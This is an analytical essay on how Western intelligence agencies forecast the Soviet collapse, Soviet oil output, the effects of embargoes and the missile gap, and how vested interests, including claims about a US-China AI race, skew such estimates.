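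Assuming the same risk of collapse every year is a simplification. The risk to China's rulers was surely higher during the protests of 1989 than in 2005, and it will probably rise when Xi, who is 73, dies or steps down. The calculation can show that a forecaster's average estimate of the risk was far too high, but it can't identify which years are dangerous.

### The judgment of 1984

Shambaugh supported his case by writing that few Western experts had foreseen the end of the Soviet Union and that the CIA had "missed it entirely". That is unfair to the agency's papers from 1989 onwards, but it reasonably describes one from July 1984, *Policy Implications of the Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth*.

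The analysts expected Soviet leaders to protect their military programmes, urge the population to live on less and sell more arms abroad. They thought that unrest, liberalisation, a new foreign policy and a militarisation of the regime were all unlikely by 1990, but only the militarisation did not happen. The other three changes all followed from Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, so the three mistakes were not independent.

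"Low" would have been defensible if the analysts had been judging only the chance that the regime would fall. A 3 percent chance of collapse each year adds up to about a 17 percent chance within six years. But unrest and liberalisation are much more common than collapse, and a change of leader by 1990 was close to certain because the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, was 72 and seriously ill.

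The CIA's earlier work gave it reasons to expect more extensive reform. In 1977 its analysts had suggested that Moscow might try a market reform with free prices for most goods, wholesale markets, profit incentives and no compulsory plans for factories. Noren points out that Gorbachev's 1987 reform contained all four. In September 1980 CIA director Stansfield Turner told Congress that a decisive change in economic policy would have to wait for new leaders. By the mid-1980s, he said, the economy might look so dismal that they would unite behind "a more liberal set of policies".

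In November 1985, after Gorbachev had taken power, the American intelligence agencies repeated the mistake in a joint estimate. They judged that the country's troubles would not challenge the Kremlin's political control for the next five years "and for the foreseeable future". Bruce Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, defends the estimate on the grounds that the collapse came just after its five-year horizon. That defence is weak. Lithuania declared independence and the Communist Party gave up its legal monopoly on power in March 1990, within the five years, and the phrase "foreseeable future" extended the claim well beyond them. The agencies did allow that social tensions might threaten the regime "at some unforeseeable future time", but that was too vague to be useful.

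### Who thought the Soviet system might break

A few people had thought a rupture was possible. Around 1970, Amalrik doubted that the Soviet Union would last until 1984 and expected a war with China to destroy it. In September 1977 Bernard Levin, a columnist for The Times of London, described a peaceful revolution led by new faces at the top of the Soviet party, which was much closer to what happened.

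William Odom, an army officer on President Carter's White House staff, also wrote in the late 1970s that internal problems could bring the Soviet Union down by the end of the century, according to his former superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* records Brzezinski recalling this at a conference in 2001. By 1987 Odom was running the National Security Agency, and he formally dissented from a joint estimate that called Gorbachev's aims bold. He thought Gorbachev was less daring than Khrushchev and more likely to sink back into the immobility of the 1970s. He misjudged Gorbachev, who was breaking the system that Odom had said could collapse.

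CIA analysts described the pressures on the Soviet regime without predicting its collapse. In 1979 they wrote that active unrest would "certainly grow" if living standards stopped rising. In December 1982 they reported that some observers expected the regime to cope, while others saw growing long-term prospects for fundamental change. In April 1983 US intelligence agencies counted more than 280 strikes, demonstrations and violent incidents since 1970. They thought this popular unrest was a greater long-term challenge to the regime than the better-known dissident intellectuals.

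These examples don't show that anyone had a reliable forecasting method. People had been predicting the end of Soviet rule since 1917, and people mostly remember the predictions that came close to when or how it ended. Levin's column is impressive because it described how the end would come about, but nobody knows how many columnists described other endings that didn't happen.

### The warnings of 1989 to 1991

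The CIA's assessment of Soviet stability changed quickly after 1988. According to *Rising Political Instability under Gorbachev* (Savranskaya, 2018), the agency concluded in December 1988 that Gorbachev's changes could take decades. Four months later its analysts wrote that the Soviet system was less stable than at any time since Stalin's purges of the 1930s. The CIA's *Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev* (1989) listed five possible outcomes, including a conservative retrenchment, a reactionary coup and "change from below". The analysts said there were too many variables to predict which would happen. By autumn 1989 they thought Gorbachev's chances of controlling events "doubtful at best".

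The White House acted on these warnings. In November 1987, Robert Gates, then the CIA's second-in-command, wrote that Gorbachev would probably outlast his adversaries at home and abroad. By September 1989, Gates was deputy national security adviser, and he asked his colleague Condoleezza Rice to begin planning in secret for a Soviet collapse.

In April 1991 the agency's Soviet office predicted that hardliners might attempt a coup, which would probably fail. In May its analysts wrote that power would shift to the republics within a year unless a coup prevented it, as The National Interest reports. Hardliners attempted the coup in August, but it collapsed within three days, and the republics took over by December.

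On 17 August 1991, the day before the plotters moved, President Bush's daily intelligence briefing warned that hardliners might act. Gates considered this a clear warning, but Bush recalled that the briefing contained nothing specific about what might happen or when. That detail could only have come from the plotters, and even Gorbachev didn't have it.

MacEachin shows that at each of Turner's four annual hearings, the CIA told Congress that Soviet leaders were aware of their difficulties. Many people still believe that the agency saw nothing. In a 1991 article, Turner wrote that the CIA's official view had "missed by a mile" and that he had never heard the agency suggest that many Soviets recognised a systemic economic problem, a claim that is hard to reconcile with his own testimony. Senator Moynihan relied on the article for years, and Berkowitz could not find any occasion when Moynihan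 quoted an intelligence paper.

Berkowitz began his career at the CIA and, like its other defenders, has a stake in the answer. But the agency's own history records serious misses. In a joint estimate of September 1986, U.S. intelligence agencies saw little reason for Gorbachev to make major concessions on arms. The CIA's history says these judgments "could not have been more wrong". In May 1988 the agencies thought Moscow would use force if necessary to keep Eastern Europe, but it let the region go the following year.

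American intelligence detected the Soviet decline by the 1970s, misjudged its political consequences from 1984 to about 1988, and gave useful warnings from 1989, though events still moved faster than it expected. Benjamin Fischer writes in *At Cold War's End* that the estimates often foresaw a development but misjudged how long it would take. Forecasts that looked alarmist turned out to be too cautious within six months or a year.

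### Why the decline came without a date

Slow growth made Soviet leaders want change, but it didn't determine who would lead the country or what they would try. Shortly before Chernenko died in March 1985, the American embassy in Moscow reported that Viktor Grishin, the city's 70-year-old party boss, had become the leading contender to succeed him. If Grishin had won, the reforms that loosened the system might have started years later or not at all. Berkowitz thinks a more ruthless leader could have held the state together for another ten or fifteen years. North Korea's survival through a famine in the 1990s suggests he may be right.

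Gorbachev's own decisions then sped up the decline. He weakened central control over factories before markets existed to replace it. His campaign against alcohol cut production of a major consumer good and the state's revenue from it. He also allowed people to complain openly, which turned shortages that earlier generations had endured in silence into a political threat.

Bad luck also hurt the Soviet economy. World energy prices fell after 1985, cutting Soviet export earnings. The Chernobyl accident happened in 1986 and the Armenian earthquake in 1988. One CIA study estimated that unusually poor weather cost Soviet farms 30 billion rubles between 1984 and 1987, about 6 percent of their reported output. A forecaster in 1984 could have known about the falling productivity, but not about these events.

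Chinese leaders have tried to learn from the Soviet collapse. Shambaugh describes hundreds of Chinese studies of it and a speech in which Xi regretted that no "real man" had stood up to Gorbachev. Two countries with similar economic weaknesses can therefore face different risks, because the rulers of one have watched the other fall. Xi concluded that he should tighten control, but this may create other dangers, such as officials who are afraid to report bad news.

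A forecaster who finds a serious weakness in a rival should give separate odds for slow growth, a financial crisis and the fall of the regime, and should ask what the government could do to prevent each one. The odds of a fall should start from the yearly rate for similar regimes and rise when a succession approaches or when leaders lose the means or will to keep control. Even a 3 percent yearly risk compounds to a 26 percent chance over ten years, so a forecaster should state the ten-year figure instead of calling the risk low.

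## Forecasts that a shortage or embargo will stop a rival

Some forecasters predict that a rival will run short of one essential thing. This is a narrower claim than predicting collapse, and it can look safer because it rests on engineering. In 1977, for example, the CIA forecast a Soviet oil crisis. Its analysts read 40 Soviet journals and correctly identified the oilfields' problems, but their estimate of 1985 production was too low by at least 95 million tons a year.

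### The oil crisis that came late

In June 1976 the agency expected Soviet oil output to reach 590 million tons in 1980, somewhat below the Soviet plan of 620 to 640 million. Nine months later it forecast that output would peak at 550 to 600 million tons a year, possibly in 1978 and certainly by the early 1980s, and then fall sharply. By July 1977 its analysts projected 8 to 10 million barrels a day for 1985, or about 400 to 500 million tons a year.

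The main problem was water, as the CIA's *A Discussion Paper on Soviet Petroleum Production* (1977) explains. Soviet engineers injected water into new fields almost from the start to push the oil towards the wells. This gave them high output from few wells, but after some years the water broke through and came up with the oil. If the share of water in the fluid is *w*, producing a ton of oil means lifting 1/(1 − *w*) tons of fluid. That is two tons at 50 percent water, roughly the national average in 1975, and five tons at 80 percent.

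Soviet wells lifted 982 million tons of fluid in 1975. The analysts calculated that to produce the planned 640 million tons of oil in 1980, the wells would have to lift 1,828 million tons of fluid if water's share of the fluid rose by 3 percentage points a year, and 3,200 million if it rose by 6. The best pumps came from America, and some lasted only 60 to 90 days at Samotlor, the giant West Siberian field that provided most of the growth in output.

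New wells were also increasingly replacing old ones instead of adding to output. Depletion had offset 68 million tons of new capacity in 1961–65 and 258 million in 1971–75. Geologists had found no field comparable to Samotlor since 1965.

The CIA's forecast for Soviet oil was nearly right about output in 1980 but badly wrong about what happened next. When output was about 11.6 million barrels a day, Forbes' *Russian roulette* reported that the year's figures tended to confirm the CIA's case. Output reached 603 million tons in 1980, barely above the forecast peak. It then rose to 616 million in 1983, dipped to 595 million in 1985, and climbed to 624 million in 1987 and 1988.

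### Why the forecast failed

Noren gives two reasons for the error. The first is that the CIA underestimated Soviet oil reserves. The Soviet government kept the figures secret, so analysts pieced them together from Soviet publications and estimated 30 to 35 billion barrels of proved reserves, meaning oil that drilling had shown to be recoverable. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated 60 to 75 billion.

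The forecast depended largely on the estimate of Soviet reserves. In its reply to the DIA, the CIA (1977) relied on an industry rule that output cannot keep growing for long once proved reserves fall below ten years of production. American output had fallen by about 1.5 million barrels a day between 1971 and 1976 after reserves dropped below that level. At the 1976 production rate of about 3.8 billion barrels a year, Soviet reserves would last eight or nine years on the CIA's estimate and 16 to 20 on the DIA's. The DIA's forecast was also wrong. Its analysts thought the Soviet Union could meet its 1980 plan because it had a good record of meeting its targets, but output fell at least 17 million tons short.

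The CIA also underestimated how quickly Moscow would move resources to Siberia. Soviet planners normally set investment for five years at a time, but they changed it in the middle of the 1976–80 plan. The analysts had thought more effort would not help much, since the Soviet Union might already be using as many workers and materials to produce oil as all the non-communist countries combined. They expected West Siberia to produce 5.0 to 5.2 million barrels a day in 1980, well below the planned 6.0 to 6.2 million. The region met the plan, producing about 50 million tons a year more than the analysts had expected.

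Outside experts had noticed a similar weakness in the CIA's work. The agency had estimated that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe would need to import 3.5 to 4.5 million barrels of oil a day by 1985. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Soviet Oil Situation* (1978) reports that the committee's staff consulted about two dozen specialists. Most praised the agency's work in general, but nearly all rejected the import figure because they thought the Soviet government could order factories to burn gas or coal and force people to save fuel.

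When Senate staff questioned the CIA's analysts, one said they had wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would import whatever oil it failed to produce. In a later paper, the analysts calculated that if the Soviet Union saved 2.5 percent of its energy, all of it in oil, its oil consumption in 1985 would fall from 10.1 to 9.4 million barrels a day. The Senate staff recommended that generalists review papers by highly trained specialists, who might otherwise predict technical outcomes that were politically unlikely.

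The problems in the oilfields did lower output a decade later. It fell after 1988, to about 570 million tons in 1990. Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet Oil Industry Woes May Extend Crisis* notes that some Western economists and geologists had warned of such a decline. Water and depletion had made the industry dependent on ever more drilling. Gorbachev's government cut state investment in the late 1980s, which left the energy industry short of money, and output suffered within a year or two. But the 1977 forecast was still wrong, because it predicted a sharp fall in the early 1980s.

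### Why the CIA doubted embargoes

CIA analysts were much better at judging shortages that Western governments tried to create. In the 1950s they studied Soviet industries one by one for weaknesses that trade controls could exploit, and found few. The tyre industry, for example, was backward and never made enough tyres, but the analysts concluded that Soviet factories could build modern equipment for it, probably by copying Western machines.

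The analysts usually gave two reasons for doubting that embargoes would work: other countries would be reluctant to join, and the Soviet bloc could adjust. In 1961 they estimated that even if America's allies in Europe and Japan took part, an embargo would deny the bloc about $4 billion of goods and would hurt mainly in the first six months.

In 1982, some American officials wanted allies to lend Moscow less. The CIA used a financial model to show that limits on new loans would make little difference to Soviet imports after 1985, because Moscow would also have less debt to repay.

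### The grain embargo of 1980

President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union on 4 January 1980, after it invaded Afghanistan. His government had offered 25 million tons for the year ending that September and now withheld 17 million. CIA and Agriculture Department analysts estimated that month that the Soviet Union could replace 6 to 9 million tons if other exporting countries cooperated with America, and 12 to 15 million if they didn't.

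The Soviet Union replaced about 8.6 million tons of American grain, according to *USSR* (1981), the CIA's review of the embargo. Argentina refused to cooperate. The other exporters promised to keep their sales to "traditional or historic levels", which in practice meant at least as much as they had ever sold. Soviet imports came to about 28 million tons, 8.4 million less than the CIA had expected without the embargo. Noren puts the loss at 6 million tons, but that figure covers the year ending in June, which included three months of heavy American shipments before the restricted year began.

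By itself, the loss would have cut the grain available for animal feed by about 8 percent, but the government drew down its stocks and held the drop to 2 percent. Meat production fell by 3 percent in 1980. The CIA's *USSR* (1980), written two months after the embargo began, had forecast a 2 percent fall, assuming a normal harvest. The 1980 harvest was poor, so the embargo probably caused only part of the 3 percent fall.

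The embargo did cause problems for the Soviet Union. The country drew down grain stocks that it needed after its second bad harvest in a row. Argentine ports were too shallow for the largest ships, so shipping grain from there took about twice as many voyages. The average cargo arriving at Soviet grain ports fell from 32,000 tons in 1975 to 18,000 in 1980, and the ports became congested. But the CIA expected imports to rise to 34 million tons the following year even if the embargo continued. By then the main limit on imports was port capacity.

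The 1980 embargo also cost the United States money, because Washington bought grain from farmers and raised price supports to protect them, according to GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting the Impact of the Soviet* (1981). Zeimetz, in *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, a study for the Agriculture Department, found little short-term effect on Soviet livestock. She also counted the embargo among several reasons why Soviet leaders later reconsidered their growing dependence on imported grain. Less dependence would have made a future American embargo less effective.

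President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law that December, the CIA's *World Grain* judged that the chances of an effective new embargo were "remote", because Moscow and Warsaw had already arranged most of their imports and other exporters were reluctant to break contracts.

### The pipeline sanctions of 1981–82

Reagan responded to martial law in Poland with sanctions on oil and gas equipment. One target was a 4,650-kilometre pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Its compressor stations, which push the gas along, were to use turbines with rotors made by the American company General Electric. In June 1982 Reagan extended the sanctions to foreign affiliates of American companies and to foreign firms using American patents and licences (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

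CIA analysts had told officials in February and March that the Soviet Union could manage without the American equipment. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) forecast that the Soviet Union would meet its delivery commitments through the 1980s. The report said gas could start flowing on schedule in 1984 through existing pipelines, which had room for at least 6 billion cubic metres a year. It expected the new pipeline to reach nearly full use in 1987, about a year later than it would have without the sanctions.

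The physics of pipelines also helped the Soviet Union. The pressure lost to friction rises roughly with the square of the flow, and the power needed is that loss multiplied by the flow, so power rises roughly with the cube of the flow. Pushing two-thirds of the gas through a pipe therefore takes about 30 percent of the power (0.67³ ≈ 0.30), close to the CIA's estimate of about a third. Missing turbines would reduce deliveries by a much smaller proportion than they reduced pumping power.

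Soviet engineers could also use their own turbines. The CIA's *Some Perspectives on the Pipeline* argued that they could develop an adequate large compressor without Western help, although it might burn more fuel and need more maintenance. The most disruptive option was to take equipment from pipelines being built for Soviet customers. This could cut those customers' gas supply for a year or two by up to 30 billion cubic metres a year, about as much as the export pipeline would deliver.

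America's allies kept supplying equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline despite Reagan's sanctions. They wanted the gas so that they could depend less on Middle Eastern oil, and the equipment orders brought jobs to depressed regions. The French and British governments ordered their companies to honour their Soviet contracts, and one of the French companies could make the turbine rotors. Reagan dropped the sanctions in November 1982, so the forecast that they would delay the pipeline by a year was never tested. Deliveries under the new contracts began in 1984.

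### Pumps and microchips

The CIA doubted some embargoes less than others. In 1970 its analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would produce about 9 million barrels of oil a day in 1975, assuming that American controls would keep it from buying high-capacity pumps, which only American companies made. Washington lifted those controls in 1971, the Soviet Union bought about a thousand pumps, and output in 1975 was 9.82 million barrels a day. One CIA analyst estimated that the pumps could have added as much as a million barrels. That may be too high, because West Siberia also beat its targets in those years. But the analysts' 1971 forecast, which assumed that the Soviet Union would get Western technology, was 9.81 to 10.01 million barrels, and actual output fell within that range.

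Microelectronics is the stronger example. A December 1986 CIA paper estimated that the Soviet Union was eight to nine years behind in developing advanced integrated circuits and might have been 18 to 19 years behind without Western help. The number of components on a leading chip was then doubling roughly every two years, so a lag of eight and a half years meant chips with about one-twentieth as many components as the best Western ones, and a lag of eighteen and a half years would have meant about one six-hundredth.

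The Soviet Union got most of this help illegally. By the early 1980s it had acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics, and the CIA estimated that Western machines made up about a third of the critical equipment in its chip production. If the controls had worked, Soviet factories would still have made chips, but the chips might have been ten years further out of date. Denying a rival technology can therefore do serious damage even if it never stops production.

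The ten-year difference is an estimate of something that never happened, and the CIA had a reason to stress the importance of the leaks because it was urging Western governments to stop them. Estimates of the actual lag also varied. According to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, American intelligence agencies put Soviet military technology about five years behind in 1983, but as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing. The controls don't explain the whole lag, since CIA papers also blamed the Soviet system, which was slow to absorb new technology, whether foreign or Soviet.

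Countries can store grain and replace one supplier's wheat with another's. Chipmaking machines come from a few companies and soon become outdated, so a country that stockpiles this year's machines still falls behind. The same problem now applies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need.

### Questions for a bottleneck forecast

These cases suggest five questions for anyone predicting that a shortage will stop a rival:

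- **How long will its stocks last?** This includes resources still in the ground, which the CIA underestimated in the case of oil. Stocks of a product that is improving quickly lose value even if nobody uses them.
- **What could do the job less well?** Less efficient turbines can still move gas, and burning coal can free oil for other uses. The forecaster should estimate how much performance the rival would lose.
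- **Who else sells it?** Promises from other governments matter less than whether their companies lose money by refusing to sell. Smuggling counts as supply as well.
- **What can the government take from other uses?** The answer should include the cost, such as gas that Soviet homes and factories would have gone without.
- **Will the shortage prevent something or delay it?** A year's delay to a gas pipeline matters little, but a permanent ten-year lag in chips would matter a great deal.

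A forecaster should subtract from the initial shortage whatever the rival can obtain, replace or divert, then estimate the delay and cost that the remaining shortage will cause. In the grain case, other sellers reduced a loss of 17 million tons to 8.4 million, and stocks covered most of the rest. A forecast that a shortage will stop a rival needs evidence that these adjustments will not be enough.

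## How political and commercial interests shape estimates

Most people who measure a rival have a stake in the result, as the CIA did in its estimate of Soviet chipmaking, because they or their employers have a policy, a budget or a product that depends on it. They can skew an estimate without lying, by picking the measure that suits them, checking only the figures they dislike, or giving an audience more of what it has rewarded before.

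The choice of what to count can alone change an estimate a great deal. In 1981 the Pentagon's public report *Soviet Military Power* put Soviet tank production in the late 1970s at 2,700 a year. Early in 1983 Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, showed reporters a chart that put it at 1,920 a year for 1974–82. Some reporters wondered whether the Soviet Union had cut production or American intelligence had been wrong. Weinberger's office eventually explained that the new figure left out tanks built for export, according to Cordesman and Schemmer's *The Failure to Defend Defense*. The larger figure shows what Soviet factories could produce, and the smaller one shows how many tanks the Soviet army received.

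Weinberger also said the Soviet Union had twenty times as many military technicians in the Third World as the United States did. To get that ratio, his staff had to leave out American civilians doing the same work and count the whole Soviet invasion force in Afghanistan. Cordesman and Schemmer wanted the public to support a strong defence, so they had no reason to play down the Soviet threat.

### The missile gap

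In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach America from Soviet soil, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. But in December 1957 they forecast 100 by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The Soviet Union had four in 1961, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. America had about forty.

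Politicians compared the number of missiles the agencies projected the Soviet Union could build with the number America planned to build. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Defense Department began to estimate how many the Soviet Union would probably build only in January 1960. Estimators also thought it prudent to lean towards the worst case, because they believed an overestimate would lead only to some unnecessary spending.

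Interests affected how analysts read the evidence. Soviet engineers did very little testing of their ICBM for a long period in 1958–59. CIA, Army and Navy analysts thought the missile had problems, while Air Force analysts thought the problems had been solved and the Soviet Union was already deploying it. The Air Force ran America's bombers and ICBMs, so a high estimate of Soviet missiles strengthened its case for more money. The Army and Navy competed with it for that money and made the lowest estimates, which were closer to the truth but also served their interests.

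Politicians also gained from the high figures for Soviet missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Arms Control Association cites research showing that he preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* also rejects the common excuse that nobody had told him the truth. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number didn't matter as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. The American Air Force and Khrushchev therefore both had an interest in exaggerating the number of Soviet missiles.

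Satellite photographs ended the missile gap in 1961, but the estimates then became too low.

| Forecast | Soviet ICBMs expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies, December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| All agencies, October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| Air Force dissent, October 1964 | 600 to 900 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

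By 1964 the agencies assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and would not try to match America. Even the Air Force, which had an interest in high estimates, forecast too few. A reader who habitually halved its figures would have expected at most 450 missiles in 1970, a third of the real number. An estimator's interest is therefore a reason to check the figure, but it doesn't show the size or even the direction of the error.

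### The finding that arrived during a buildup

In the late 1970s CIA analysts kept forecasting that Soviet military spending would grow by 4 to 5 percent a year. In April 1981 they backed this forecast with a study that drew on more than 40 research projects. A year later they re-examined their figures and found that Soviet purchases of new weapons had stopped growing years earlier. In 1983 they reported that these purchases had been flat since 1976.

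Noren writes that senior CIA and Pentagon officials strongly resisted the new estimate because it came as Reagan's military buildup was accelerating. White House papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Threat* (1983) show officials looking for a way to present it. They drafted testimony for the Pentagon conceding that Soviet procurement had grown little or not at all for four or five years, but adding that it had levelled off about 60 percent above American spending. Both statements agreed with the CIA's estimates, but supporters of the buildup quoted the level while critics quoted the growth rate.

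In September 1983 the Christian Science Monitor's *CIA, Pentagon disagree on Soviet arms spending* reported that the CIA put recent growth in total Soviet military spending at 2 percent a year, while the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put it at 6 to 7 percent and saw no slowdown. Senator William Proxmire, a critic of Pentagon budgets, pointed out that the DIA had not adjusted for inflation. Hamm (1983), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited DIA testimony as proof that the administration had to build up the US military.

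In January 1984 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, asked the CIA and the Pentagon to agree on a method. He wrote that he mainly wanted to avoid "the periodic disagreements over the trends", and he offered to cancel an outside review if they succeeded. Two weeks later a senior Pentagon official told a White House aide, according to her notes, that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and CIA director William Casey apparently thought they only had to "sing with one tune", and that the work so far had consisted of a joint fact sheet and a press briefing.

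Casey had also ended the CIA's annual public comparison of Soviet and American military spending. A spokesman said this was part of a general policy against publishing on military matters. Some CIA staff suspected that the comparison had exposed weaknesses in the agency's analysis, and one analyst asked whether the next edition would have revealed the levelling-off. Cordesman and Schemmer could not confirm either suspicion. CIA analysts later drafted a paper, which the agency never issued, arguing that Soviet planners had intended the slowdown. That conclusion would have been awkward for anyone who described a relentless buildup.

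Later assessments supported the CIA's finding. *Soviet Arms Procurement Was Flat for 6 Years, Two Agencies Now Agree* (Guidry, 1985) reported that government analysts had told reporters in February 1985 that the DIA now agreed procurement had been flat from 1977 to 1983. Pentagon spokesmen could not recall Weinberger ever mentioning the finding. A joint report in 1986 put procurement growth at about 1 percent a year for 1975–81, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. The agencies still disagreed about the next three years, partly because the DIA counted only 350 major weapons systems while the CIA tried to count everything. In 1989 the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Military Production, 1975-88* concluded that Soviet factories had built fewer major weapons in the 1980s than in the 1970s, though their output was still extraordinary by any standard.

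### A rival team that made things worse

One remedy for biased estimates is to give a second team the same evidence. In 1976 some members of the president's intelligence advisory board thought the official estimates of Soviet forces were too complacent. Their complaint was reasonable, because the agencies had underestimated Soviet missile numbers for much of the 1960s. George Bush, then the CIA's director, let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, see the secret data and write its own report.

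Team B forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also expected a mobile defence against ballistic missiles, which the Soviet Union never fielded. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous. It wrote that the needs of the civilian economy had not limited Soviet strategic forces and were unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of their military spending.

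Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong, and that the errors always exaggerated the threat. He had worked on official estimates himself and may have been biased, but the bomber count doesn't depend on his opinion. The official estimates of the period also mostly overstated the threat, so Team B pushed them further in the wrong direction. The organisers had chosen people for their hard-line views and recruited nobody to argue that the estimates were too high. Team B and the official analysts never fully debated their differences, and someone quickly leaked Team B's conclusions to the press.

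### When pessimism pays

After 1989 the incentives changed, and people trusted low estimates of Soviet income because they were low. An economist who defended a higher estimate risked looking naive about communism. Harrison adds that Soviet economists who had spent years fighting official lies tended to believe that one figure was true and the rest were false.

The same mood helped sustain Senator Moynihan's claim that the CIA had missed the Soviet decline. Moynihan cited his own 1979 article as proof of his foresight, but Trachtenberg notes in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* that the article used growth figures much like the CIA's. It also warned that a declining Soviet Union might seize the Persian Gulf oil fields, which gave no reason to oppose American rearmament. Trachtenberg says nobody pointed this out at the time. A Washington Post columnist was still repeating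 Moynihan's claim in 1995, four years after the House's outside economists had rejected it.

Forecasters of China's collapse have enjoyed similar protection. An opinion piece in Asia Times argues that their forecasts survive because they give investors a respectable reason to stay away, let governments avoid admitting that they face an equal, and give the media a better story. It contrasts Nouriel Roubini, who by 2015 had replaced his hard-landing forecast with a "bumpy landing", with the American strategist Peter Zeihan, who keeps predicting collapse but moves the date. The piece goes too far in treating every error as an underestimate of China, because forecasts that China would soon overtake America also failed, and they had eager readers too.

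If a regime has a 3 percent chance of falling each year, someone who predicts its fall every year for 25 years is more likely than not to be right once, even without any skill. People will remember that success, as they remember Roubini's warning before the 2008 financial crisis, and few will count the failed predictions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that experts in demand with the media tended to forecast worse than their less famous colleagues.

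### Who gains from claims about Chinese AI

Chip sellers gain if Washington believes export controls are failing. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Within hours the company published a softer statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds behind America". A month later President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Huang gave no date and didn't define winning, so nobody can score the forecast. His argument that controls push Chinese buyers towards Chinese chips may still be right, despite his commercial interest.

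American AI companies gain from a rival that seems close, because it strengthens their case for public support and light regulation. In November 2024 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that America faced a "compute gap", according to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. If he meant that China had more computing power, the evidence contradicts him. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that America had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 percent. America had also been ahead during the supposed missile gap. Other companies have asked for different help. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has argued for stricter export controls.

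Officials who want a national programme also gain from a close race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental tasks. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete searched the commission's 793-page report and found no evidence for this claim. The report mentioned AGI only a few times, in the passages recommending that America race to build it. Helberg's claim gained some support in February 2025, when the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, named AGI as the company's main goal. But that did not show that China had a government programme like the one the commission had proposed for America.

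Officials who defend existing controls are tempted to underestimate a rival's progress. In September 2023, weeks after Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that her department did not "have any evidence" that China could make such chips at scale. That may have been true at the time, but in 2024 Huawei sold more than 40 million phones in China, many of them with chips of that class. Official estimates of Huawei's AI chip output need the same scrutiny, although officials who want tighter rules can also gain from high estimates.

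Ambitious targets help Chinese companies attract investors, customers and state support. In May 2023 the Chinese company iFlytek promised that by 24 October its Spark model would beat ChatGPT in Chinese and equal it in English. On 24 October iFlytek announced that it had met this target, which it had chosen itself. OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, two months before iFlytek made the promise. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and that its rivals may then spend heavily to copy them.

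A company facing sanctions also has reason to understate its abilities, so that it looks less threatening. In June 2025 Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told the party newspaper People's Daily that America had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its chips were still a generation behind. Readers therefore can't adjust all Chinese claims downward by the same amount, and the same is true of Soviet growth rates.

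### What keeps estimates honest

Outside review works best when the reviewers ask for evidence and have no conclusion to defend. In January 1960 Khrushchev said that his armed forces had 3.6 million men, while the American estimate was 4.3 million. CIA director Allen Dulles ordered a new review. Each American military service counted its Soviet counterpart, and their combined total was even higher than the earlier estimate. CIA analysts then made the services justify it unit by unit, and for many units they could not. By May all the services had accepted that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".

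Published methods help people without access to secrets check estimates. Proxmire could explain part of the gap between the CIA's and the DIA's estimates in 1983 because he knew that only one agency had adjusted for inflation. When Casey stopped the annual comparison, outsiders lost the detail they needed for such checks.

One of the White House papers from the 1983 dispute proposed a stricter test. The agencies would set every estimate of Soviet military spending, including those by outside scholars, beside the CIA's and compare each with figures that émigrés and Soviet officials had later revealed. They would also have to establish whether each estimator already knew those figures, because an estimator who did would deserve no credit for matching them.

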